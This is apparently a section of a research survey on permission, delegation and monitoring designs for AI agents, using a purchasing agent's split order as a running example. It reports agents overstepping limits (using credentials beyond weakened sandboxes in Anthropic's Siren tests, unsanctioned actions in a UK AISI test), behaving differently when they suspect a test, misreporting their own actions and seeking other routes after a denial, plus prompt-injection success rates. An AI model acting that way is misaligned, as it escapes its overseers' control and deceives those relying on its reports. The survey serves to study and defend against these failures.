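Agent identity is another area of agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that frameworks are "increasingly converging" on it, and cites the EU, Singapore and China. But the EU provision it relies on applies only to high-risk systems. China's plan calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment and declared capabilities. A supplier would still need a way to see the purchasing agent's $5,000 limit.

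The frameworks conflict most clearly over whose authority counts. Suppose an office manager had told the agent to split the order. That instruction would satisfy China's Implementation Opinions, but not Singapore's framework unless the manager was entitled to waive the policy. Under UK payment law, the question would be whether the company, as the payer, had consented. A multinational using the same agent in all three countries can't rely on a single definition of authority, so its safest course is to apply the narrowest limit.

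The security agencies also recommend comprehensive logs that include prompts, memory and internal reasoning, but data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. This conflict is manageable for the split order, where a few documents are enough. It is harder to manage for the ranking, because a company may not know which supplier information it will need until somebody alleges bias.

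The frameworks differ on whether the company should have such an agent. IMDA accepts agents that make payments, with approval where the stakes justify it. The five-country guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Small orders from approved suppliers may qualify, but probably not if the agent can also access the supplier database.

Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports on a March 2026 paper from the UK's DRCF, which found that an agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. These duties create work for deployers but don't necessarily protect everyone affected. For example, a small limited company that the purchasing agent ranks last may not be protected under any of the four.

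### Outsiders and chains of agents

The rejected supplier is in the weakest position in this case. The buyer can change the agent's limits, and a supplier that received an order can enforce it, but a rejected supplier has no contract to enforce. None of the five frameworks clearly requires a private buyer to notify it, explain the ranking or reconsider. IMDA could partly close this gap by extending its advice on human contact points for an agent's users to the businesses the agent evaluates.

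Responsibility becomes harder to establish when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the purchasing agent asks another company's sourcing agent to find $9,800 of goods, and the sourcing agent splits the order when it deals with the supplier's sales agent. The buyer may say that its limit applied to the whole purchase, and the sourcing company may say that nobody told its agent about a limit.

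IMDA recommends that an agent's authorisations generally be non-transferable, so the sourcing agent would need its own. The five-country guidance recommends refusing access to any agent that is not in a trusted registry. A company that followed this strictly would have to register every outside agent before dealing with it, which is feasible for ten regular suppliers but not for an open market. The Mills Review's proposal for agent identities would help more because, according to Addleshaw Goddard, it also includes a digital identity for the person who grants the authority.

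Each company may also keep good logs that nobody can combine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the EU AI Act, NIST's work and Singapore's framework, and finds that their approaches to auditing all assume one application and one transaction. To trace the split order, an investigator would have to match records from three companies, whose clocks may differ, and establish who authorised the action, on what basis and for what purpose. The paper also notes that the EU AI Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not a technical design, so the three companies could each keep adequate logs in incompatible formats. Unless their contracts require them to share logs, the buyer may have to sue to see the others' records.

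*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that better records can't always solve the problem. The EU AI Act assumes that providers and deployers can bear meaningful responsibility. According to the paper's mathematical model, this assumption may fail when people and highly autonomous agents form feedback loops and the system's combined autonomy exceeds a threshold. The larger the smallest loop, the higher the threshold. In the model, systems without such loops remain governable however autonomous they are.

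The ranking of suppliers could form such a loop. The agent ranks established suppliers higher, the manager buys from them, and those orders raise them further in the next ranking. After a year, neither the manager nor the agent's developer may be able to say where the preference came from. But the theorem concerns meaningful responsibility, and the law can make a company pay without finding anyone who foresaw or controlled the result, as strict liability already does. The purchasing company can also break the loop by occasionally giving small orders to new suppliers and comparing how they perform.

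## Designs for agent permissions and monitoring

The purchasing company's $5,000 limit has no effect until somebody builds it into the software the agent uses. Engineers have to decide what the agent can access, what the system checks before each action, when a person must approve it, and what evidence remains afterwards. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the most important tasks in AI security, and permission frameworks for agents came third. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

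### How a user grants access to an agent

Most designs start from the OAuth standard. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July requires authorisation servers to implement version 2.1 of it. A manager who connects a purchasing agent to the company's ordering system would typically go through these steps:

1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to an authorisation server, which checks who the manager is.
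2. The server shows what access the agent wants, such as reading the catalogue and placing orders, and the manager consents.
3. The server issues an access token, a piece of data that the software can present instead of a password.
4. The software sends the token with each request, and the ordering system checks that the token is valid and covers that kind of request.

The token has a scope (the kinds of action it covers) and an expiry time. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists extensions that restrict a token to one service or add structured details to the scope, which could include an amount.

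The token should also show who is acting. *AI Identity* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens. To get one, the agent presents its own credential and the user's token. The new token names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the ordering system can log that the agent placed an order for the manager. If the agent reused the manager's token, the log would show only the manager.

Fixed scopes suit agents poorly because they describe kinds of action, whereas a user has a particular task in mind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of the scope "files.read", which doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive them, or that access should end with the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that if a token allows payments up to $500 and the user tells the agent to pay $100, a payment of $499 is still within the scope. The paper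 proposes using the user's request to derive the exact calls each service should expect, so that the service can reject any others.

Scopes also can't forbid combinations of permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a token that permits reading documents and sending email but can't prevent an agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. An agent may also continue working long after the user has left, so the Agentic AI Foundation expects more use of refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, and of incremental authorisation, which adds access as the task requires it. Refresh tokens keep long tasks running but also leave access open when nobody is monitoring the agent.

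### Delegation that can only shrink

An agent often passes part of its work to a sub-agent. Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow. Let P be the delegator's set of permissions and Q the delegate's. The rule requires

Q ⊆ P

which means that every permission in Q must also be in P. For a chain with permission sets P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ, it follows that Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, so the last agent can't receive a permission that the first person lacked. In the purchasing company, the sets might look like this:

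| | Catalogue | Orders | Supplier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read all of it | Any approved supplier, up to $20,000 each | Add and remove |
| Purchasing agent | Read all of it | Any approved supplier, up to $5,000 each | No access |
| Sub-agent for stationery | Read the stationery pages | One approved supplier, up to $500 each | No access |

If the purchasing agent tried to let the sub-agent add a supplier, the system should refuse, because the purchasing agent does not have that permission itself. But attenuation would not have stopped the purchasing agent from using the stored administrator password, because it did not get that access through the delegation chain.

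The subset rule also doesn't limit totals. The purchasing agent could create 20 sub-agents with a $500 limit each, and every delegation would be valid even though together they could spend $10,000. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deals with this by subtracting whatever an agent delegates from its own budget, so an agent with $5,000 that gives a sub-agent $500 keeps $4,500. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have increased its own budget by giving a sub-agent minus $1,000. The developers fixed this in the next version.

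Attenuation is hard to enforce across many systems. Under OAuth, only the authorisation server can narrow a token's scope, according to *AIP* (2026). An older design, the macaroon, lets whoever holds the token add restrictions. The holder attaches a condition, such as "stationery only", and computes a new signature from the old one. The recipient can add further conditions but can't remove this one without invalidating the signature. Google DeepMind researchers have built on macaroons for delegation between agents, though *AIP* describes their conditions as too simple for rules about budgets.

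OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* stresses that recording the chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that cryptography can prevent later delegations from expanding the initial scope, but that a model may have chosen that scope. If the initial scope was too broad, later ones may be too.

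### A framework for delegation and scope

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose checking delegation afresh at every request instead of fixing it in a token. The two Huawei researchers distinguish six types of delegation, some of which can be combined:

- Full: the agent can do whatever the delegator can.
- Scoped: the agent receives only some of the delegator's actions or resources.
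- Conditional: the delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network.
- Depth-bounded: the agent can pass authority on only a set number of times, and a limit of zero forbids it.
- Temporal: the delegation expires.
- Group: several people must agree, for example two out of three managers.

One framework adds agents to a company's existing access policy. An agent may use a permission on a resource only if a human holds that permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

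Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents leaves every human's access unchanged, and that the system grants an agent access only when all three conditions hold. Withdrawing the manager's delegation therefore also cuts off the sub-agents, unless they have another valid chain of delegation. The proofs assume a well-formed policy and apply only to systems that send every request through the check.

They also don't establish that each delegation in the chain is narrower than the one before. That requires a way to rank scopes, which Ibrahim and Li leave to whoever writes the policy. It is often unclear which of two scopes is narrower. For example, "edit the budget report" and "read all finance files" each allow something the other doesn't.

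The framework can limit the harm from some prompt injections. In one example, a design document contains an instruction to push the company's code to production. The agent that reads the document has read-only access, so it can't obey. But its summary might repeat the instruction to the planning agent, which can delegate access to the code. If the planning agent were then misled, every check would pass.

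The evaluation measured only speed and memory. Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, and ran 1,000 operations for each case. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without agents, and memory use rose by at most 20%. The tests ran no actual AI agents, so the results show that such checks are practical for companies to run, but not how many harmful actions they would prevent.

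### Why a permitted action can still be wrong

Access control determines whether an agent may issue refunds of up to $200, for example, but not whether a particular $150 refund needs a manager's consent because the customer has already had three. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a further check between permission and execution. Their framework, AgentBound, compares each proposed action with three sets of rules:

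- Delegated authorisation covers the agent's access and spending limits.
- The owner's "constitution", which the owner signs, states when the agent should act, ask or refrain.
- The site's action contract describes what the action does to the target system, including whether anyone can reverse it.

Each produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one applies. If the purchasing agent's token permits a $4,000 order but the constitution requires review of anything non-refundable, a manager has to approve it. Approval satisfies the review but can't create a missing permission. This gives companies an order of precedence for conflicting rules, which Singapore's framework lacks, but a single badly written rule can block legitimate work.

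AgentBound also covers agents that run unattended on a schedule. The owner signs a long-lived "standing delegation" that can't be used directly. Before each run, the system derives a short-lived permission from it and loads the newest constitution, so any rule the owner has changed since the last run takes effect.

Kaul and colleagues have published a plan for testing AgentBound but no results yet. They acknowledge that AgentBound depends on the quality of the rules, can't detect prompt injection, and has no effect on actions that bypass it.

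The timing of a check also matters. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading order that the system approves and places in a queue. Before a worker process submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. A system that checked only when the order entered the queue would let it through. The proposed system numbers each version of the agent's authority, so it can reject an order approved under version 41 once version 42 is in force.

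### The split order and the running total

The purchasing agent's two $4,900 orders each pass a check applied to one order at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent that may spend $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The paper argues that a more accurate check on individual purchases can't help, because no single purchase contains the information that reveals the violation.

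The solution is to check the running total. If *s* is the amount already ordered for the same request and *a* is the new order, the agent may proceed without approval only if

s + a ≤ $5,000

For the first order, 0 + 4,900 = 4,900, which passes. For the second, 4,900 + 4,900 = 9,800, so the system stops it and refers it to the manager.

Someone still has to define which orders count towards the total. A daily total is easy to compute, but it would exclude a second order placed the next morning, and two unrelated purchases on the same day would trigger a needless review. A total for each request fits the policy better but requires the system to link every order to the request that prompted it.

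The check can also fail if both orders arrive at once, whether from one agent or two. Each check may read a total of zero before either order has gone through, so both pass. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this "stale authorisation". *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids it by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Approvals can also become stale, because other orders may use up the department's budget while a manager considers a purchase. The system must therefore either reserve the money beforehand or check the budget again after the manager approves.

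A limit that only the buyer can see doesn't help the bank or the supplier. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, partly addresses this. According to *ActWithin* (2026), the user approves a mandate that contains limits and identifies the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later presents this mandate with a signed mandate for the specific purchase. The merchant verifies the authority for the checkout, and the payment side verifies the authority to pay. Mandates can include a cumulative budget. But AP2 counts approvals and presented mandates, while *ActWithin* counts successful payments, so their totals could differ after a failed payment.

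### Hard rules and model-based checks

Auditors can read hard rules, and these rules can also depend on what an agent has already seen. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can name the recipient in advance, but a rule can require the agent to read the transaction history first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there.

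Hard rules work badly when the decision depends on meaning, such as whether an email reveals a trade secret. A model can judge this, but it can make mistakes, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some attempts to exceed authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

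Cyber Sierra, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, uses a model and separate metrics to check the work of an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The model judges whether each answer addresses the question and matches the evidence, while the metrics score its relevance. If an answer still fails after three attempts, the system ends the run. The agent used to rely on expired documents. The company addressed this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that the system could exclude old ones automatically, rather than by adding another model.

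A sensible way to combine the two is to let a model make a decision stricter but never looser. A model could then send a suspicious $300 order to a manager, but it couldn't approve a $9,800 one. Even hard rules may rest on a mistaken judgement. *Sapien* generates its policies as the agent works, and if a policy is too broad, the system will enforce the wrong limit.

### Terminal 3's payroll credential

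Terminal 3's payroll agent calculates salaries, checks expense claims and starts the monthly bank transfer. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that sets out:

- which employees' records the agent can use;
- the government contribution rates that apply;
- the limits and permitted categories for expenses;
- the maximum for the combined transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin.

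The agent never has access to salary figures, identity numbers or bank details. These stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that does the sensitive calculations and gives the agent only reference codes and the reasons for any problems. All the agent's actions pass through this environment, which blocks and logs any that the credential does not permit.

The total limit would catch a series of small overpayments that together exceeded the margin, but not two employees being paid each other's salaries, because the total would stay the same. The agent cross-references account details to prevent such errors, but the case study gives no error rate. Because the case study describes the company's own technology, it is better evidence that such a design can be built than of how well it works.

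### Tencent's graded approvals

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action against rules that forbid actions, then against rules that allow them, and sending everything else to a human for approval. With this order, a broad permission can't override a prohibition. The purchasing company could forbid the agent to add suppliers, allow orders while the running total is at most $5,000, and send the rest to the manager.

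CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, has different defaults for different actions:

| Action | Default approval |
|---|---|
| Read files and folders | None |
| Change files | Required; lasts for one session |
| Run shell commands | Required; lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Fetch material from the network | Required |
| Use outside tools through MCP | Depends on allow, ask and deny rules; a new server needs a trust check |

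Users and organisations can change these defaults, such as by relaxing them for a prototype with no access to live systems. It seems odd that approval for a shell command can be permanent while approval to edit a file expires with the session, since a shell command can also change or delete files. Tencent reduces this risk by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again.

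### What to log

A useful log has to let an investigator reconstruct a decision as well as an action. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that it should connect the person who started the work to every later delegation, access to data and combined result. The record should also be self-contained, because the permissions in force today may differ from those at the time. For the second $4,900 order, it might contain:

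| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original request | Office manager asks for $9,800 of chairs |
| Who acted | Purchasing agent, under the manager's delegation |
| Proposed action | Order chairs for $4,900 from an approved supplier |
| Rule applied | $5,000 limit per request, version 3 |
| Information used | $4,900 already ordered for this request |
| Verdict | Stop and ask the manager |
| Approver and time | No answer yet |
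| Result | No order placed |

Because agents produce so many records, IMDA advises companies to decide what the logs are for and to prioritise risky activities, such as payments and database changes. To help locate the source of a failure, it also recommends monitoring several layers, including the user's exchange with the agent, the agent's tool use and the model's reasoning.

The company must also protect these records from the agent and from staff who might want to hide a mistake. A common method is to store in each record a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next record. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild it, so the company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

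AgentBound produces signed "governance receipts". The agent signs a record of the action and the verdict, and the governance service then signs both the record and the agent's signature. An auditor can later retrieve the rules in force at the time and repeat the decision. A valid receipt doesn't prove that the rules were good or the information true, and an action that bypassed the service leaves no receipt. Comparing receipts with bank statements and suppliers' invoices would help to find such actions.

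### Alerts and stopping an agent

IMDA suggests three ways to raise alerts. Fixed thresholds detect known problems, such as too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Statistical methods detect departures from the agent's usual behaviour. Other agents can also watch for inconsistencies. The response can depend on the alert: the purchasing company might review an unusually expensive paper order at the end of the day, but pause the agent immediately if it uses a password nobody gave it.

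Pausing an agent is less effective if its tokens remain valid. An agent that takes *v* actions per second and has a token lasting *T* seconds could take up to *v* × *T* actions after someone withdraws its authority. At ten actions per second with a five-minute token, that is 3,000 actions. Tallam cites a proposal to limit the number of actions between checks instead of the time. If the agent has to check after every 20 actions, it can take at most 20 without authority, however fast it works. More frequent checks put more load on the authorisation system.

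The system also needs a safe response when a check fails or no approver answers. Tallam describes a real business platform that was supposed to restrict each user to one workspace. When it failed to connect a session to a workspace, it silently gave the user a wider scope. No attacker was involved. The engineers fixed this by making the platform refuse the request whenever it could not connect the session to a workspace.

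Refusing by default can delay urgent work. An order may wait all night for a manager, for example. To avoid this, a company can name a deputy approver or decide in advance which actions may go ahead at a lower limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. A refusal may therefore achieve little if it blocks one command but leaves the agent another way to get the same result.

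### Approval fatigue

Participants in the same study described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline, and a tool that treats it as a sign of trust could wrongly relax its checks. Some users turn approval off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script can look routine whatever code the script contains.

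*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of prompts:

| Method | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Approves the whole plan once | Problems may appear only during the work |
| Session approval | Grants access for the whole session | The agent gains more freedom than the person may notice |
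| Automatic approval in a sandbox | Lets the agent act freely in an isolated environment | Fails if someone sets up the isolation wrongly |
| Risk-based screening | Reviews only actions that the system considers risky | Depends on the system's judgement of risk |

The paper found that risk-based screening was the only design claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, but that no product had adopted it by May 2026. CodeBuddy comes close, because it requests approval again for suspicious commands. GovTech chose sandboxes for its coding assistants so that they can run some commands without approval. Sandboxes work for unreleased code, but a purchasing agent can't place a real order inside one.

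Better prompts can help with the approvals that remain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. For example, "Approve order for $4,900?" looks harmless, but a manager could see the problem if the prompt were "Approve a second order, bringing this request to $9,800 against a limit of $5,000?" *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

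The paper on forbidden workflows also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. The system should therefore tie each approval to the exact supplier, goods, amount and delivery address, and ask for approval again if the agent changes any of them.

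## Controlled tests of agents and of their safeguards

A permission system is worth using only if agents would otherwise take unauthorised actions, and if it stops them without blocking too much legitimate work. Researchers test both conditions by giving an agent a task in an artificial environment, where they know what the agent is allowed to do and can record every step. The rates they find depend heavily on how they built the environment.

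### Leaving a weakened sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox. The test, Siren, gives a model routine tasks in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish. In an invented example, an agent compiling a sales report lacks one file, and there is a copy in a folder that the sandbox should have blocked. The agent can open the folder, but nobody has authorised it to do so.

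Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The distinction matters because a model may look into the wrong folder by mistake, but it rarely logs in by mistake with a password it found there. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic runs Siren on new models before deployment, so these figures probably come from it. They also matter to customers without access to Mythos because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the widely available Fable is the same underlying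 model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

Every Siren scenario contains both a weakness and a reason to use it. Most real tasks probably contain neither, so a company shouldn't expect misuse in 3% of its agent's work. The figures are more useful for comparing models, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is large. Models also leave sandboxes that nobody weakened for a test. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

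### When the model suspects a test

Tests that tempt an agent to take unauthorised actions can overstate how often it would take them in real use. They can also understate it if the agent suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios. It oversteps at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The researchers then observe

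r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

An observed overstepping rate of 3.1% is compatible with very different rates in the scenarios that the model did not suspect were tests. At one hypothetical extreme, if the model suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and never overstepped in those, its rate in the rest would be 31%. At the other, if suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups.

Researchers can compare runs in which a model says it may be in a test with runs in which it does not. This helps only partly, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways. For example, a clumsy scenario might both look artificial and give the model less reason to misbehave.

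This uncertainty has already divided Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which both studied Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the institute. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real work if it comes from training, but much of it may not if it comes from awareness of the evaluation.

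### Ordinary office tasks

Agents can also overstep when nobody is trying to trick them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during routine work with no attacker. They gave three unnamed models 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, processing refunds and booking a flight. Each institute built its own environment and ran every task ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs.

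In one task, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails all five attendees a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a reminder to consider suing the other company, which the agent should send only to the three attendees from its own company. The agent has permission to read the notes and email everyone, so only its own judgement prevents it from sending the reminder to the two outsiders.

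Another model graded each run against between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. The table shows the share of runs that met all of them:

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
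| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The models met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, so most failed runs involved a few lapses. This pattern is expected when a run has many chances to go wrong. For example, an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten in only about 35% of runs.

Agents often did a task well but unsafely. When Model A wrote public help articles from internal customer records in Korea's environment, it met every correctness criterion but only 58.3% of the safety criteria. A customer who judged the agent only by the articles' usefulness would have been satisfied despite the safety failures.

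The opposite mistake is to count an agent as safe because it did nothing. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes excluded safety criteria that a run never reached and counted them separately. For Model C on the Korean tasks in Korea's environment, 19.1% of the safety criteria were never reached.

Baek and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to reproduce results across the two environments, but in five of the table's six rows the results differ by less than five percentage points. The exception is Model B on the Singapore tasks, where the gap is 23 points. A buyer who had seen only Singapore's results would have thought that model much more dependable.

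The tests have other weaknesses. The model that graded the runs also played the user, and a review found gaps in its judgements. Some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, and some misreported what they had done. The last finding supports IMDA's advice to examine an agent's whole workflow, since its final message may be wrong.

### Agents under attack

Rates are much higher when someone tries to mislead the agent. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, each combined with five prompt injections. The attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average when the agent decided one step at a time, and in 79.05% when it first wrote a plan. A plan gives the agent something to check suspicious instructions against. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complex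 instructions.

These percentages measure the models' resistance to carefully designed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers target real agents. They also include attacks that cause only minor interference, such as marking an unfinished task as done, and these usually succeeded most often. A company that wants to know whether its agent takes unauthorised actions without an attacker's prompting needs a test like Siren or the two institutes' office tasks.

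### What permission controls cost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a test of least privilege should count false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, because a control could prevent every unauthorised action by refusing all actions. The test should also check that the control works with existing identity systems and preserves the audit trail. The field has no agreed criteria, so published results are hard to compare.

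Three recent evaluations report both sides of the trade-off, though they control different things:

- *PRISM* (2026) works out which permissions a role needs by studying how agents complete tasks. This is for new agents, which have no history of access decisions to learn from.
- *SkillScope* (2026) restricts "skills", packages that teach an agent how to do a kind of task. It keeps excessive actions off the normal path but leaves them available when the task requires and authorises them.
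- Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, leave the permissions alone and train a small model to use no more authority than its task needs.

| Evaluation | Excess access or actions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *PRISM* | Permissions per role fell by 78.3%; the reach of a compromised agent fell from 100% to 15.9% | 78.2% succeeded |
| *SkillScope* | Over-privileged actions fell from 279 to 31 | All 249 legitimate tasks still completed |
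| Tu and Tu | Excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79% | Tasks completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48% |

*PRISM*'s controls would prevent most of the damage a hijacked agent could do to a company, but more than a fifth of tasks failed. How many of those failures the controls caused depends on how often the same agents fail with full access. *PRISM* correctly predicted whether a task needed a permission 88.7% of the time. A wrong prediction can block useful work or leave a dangerous permission in place, and for a purchasing agent the second mistake could be far more expensive.

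*SkillScope* had no such loss on its test tasks, but the agents became much worse at legitimate work when the researchers simply deleted the excessive actions. The results differed because some actions are excessive for one task and necessary for another. A skill that prepares invoices may need to email a customer when asked to send an invoice, but not when asked to check one.

In Tu and Tu's tests, safe completion rose by 34 percentage points, while excess-authority errors fell by less than four, so most of the gain probably came from finishing tasks properly rather than from exceeding authority less often. The model had not trained on the 500 test tasks, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but the headline result comes from one selected training run. Tu and Tu recommend training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not as a replacement.

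Telling a model the rules can also help. In Siren, simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's mitigations include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. The models had probably reached outside partly because they did not know where the limits were. But a detailed description of a sandbox might make a model suspect it is being tested, so some of the reduction may not carry over to real use. Anthropic also used Siren to tune "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run.

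Most evaluations compare how an agent behaves with and without a control. Models are partly random, so its behaviour may differ even if the control had no effect. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids this problem by recording an agent's request once and submitting the identical request under different permission rules. A single success rate combines whether an attack deceived the model with whether the deceived model could then do any harm, and this method separates them. For instance, the purchasing agent might believe a forged email asking it to add a supplier but be unable to do so because it has no access to the supplier list.

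The method isolates the effect of a rule on one request. It is less informative about what the agent does next, because the agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same result. The experiments also used small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may be better at finding such alternatives.

### The data boundaries at City Developments

Managers at City Developments use a chatbot built from several agents to ask about property, finance, commercial and hospitality data. Some managers are allowed to see only some of these domains. A supervising agent checks each user's role and passes the question to the agent for the right domain.

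*CityInsights*, a case study from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against the four domains, giving 28 combinations. Knovel logged in to restricted accounts, asked for data outside their scope, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. The tests covered about 1,000 interactions.

The system consistently blocked direct requests, but some indirect ones succeeded, and the chatbot's helpfulness sometimes led it to confirm or correct restricted figures. The failures appeared only under a combination of conditions, so a tester who tried each condition separately would have concluded that the boundary was secure.

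City Developments closed the gap, and a second round of tests confirmed it. But the stricter system also began refusing to explain its reasoning, although it had explained it well before. Anyone investigating a doubtful answer would have had to do without those explanations. Without the second round, the company might not have discovered this until after launch.

The case study classifies each test as a pass or a fail but gives no overall failure rate. The testers chose their questions to find weaknesses, so even a published rate would not describe ordinary use. The case study also supports IMDA's preference for fixed rules over a model's judgement. The supervising agent had to recognise that an indirect question concerned restricted data, whereas a database that blocked a property manager's account from hotel revenue would do so regardless of the question's wording.

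The work took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments about 50. A large property group can afford that, but a small company that buys an agent for routine orders may decide that such a test costs more than the agent saves.

### People who check an agent's work

CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes Singapore's other test, which gave agents a whole browser. Google and three government agencies spent about four months from August 2025 testing how computer-use agents checked government websites, tested the safety of chatbots, and helped people apply for social assistance.

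The agents found faults that the testers had planted on websites. They also entered test prompts into chatbots almost perfectly, though IMDA notes they had difficulty copying long answers from screenshots. In the social assistance trial, the testers gave the agent personal details that the application didn't require, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in what IMDA calls a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had.

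Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that the agent occasionally asked a person to confirm before entering such details. The person then has to know that the form doesn't need those details, and an applicant anxious about being refused help may well agree to everything. The trial shows that the fault occurs under realistic conditions and suggests a possible cause, but without the number of cases, nobody can tell whether a later version has improved.

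Experiments on people suggest that approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants worked with agents on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents planned each task and then carried out the plan, and the experimenters varied how much people took part in each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary. But participants readily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. That is a problem for companies that hope to reduce approval fatigue by having a manager approve the whole plan once.

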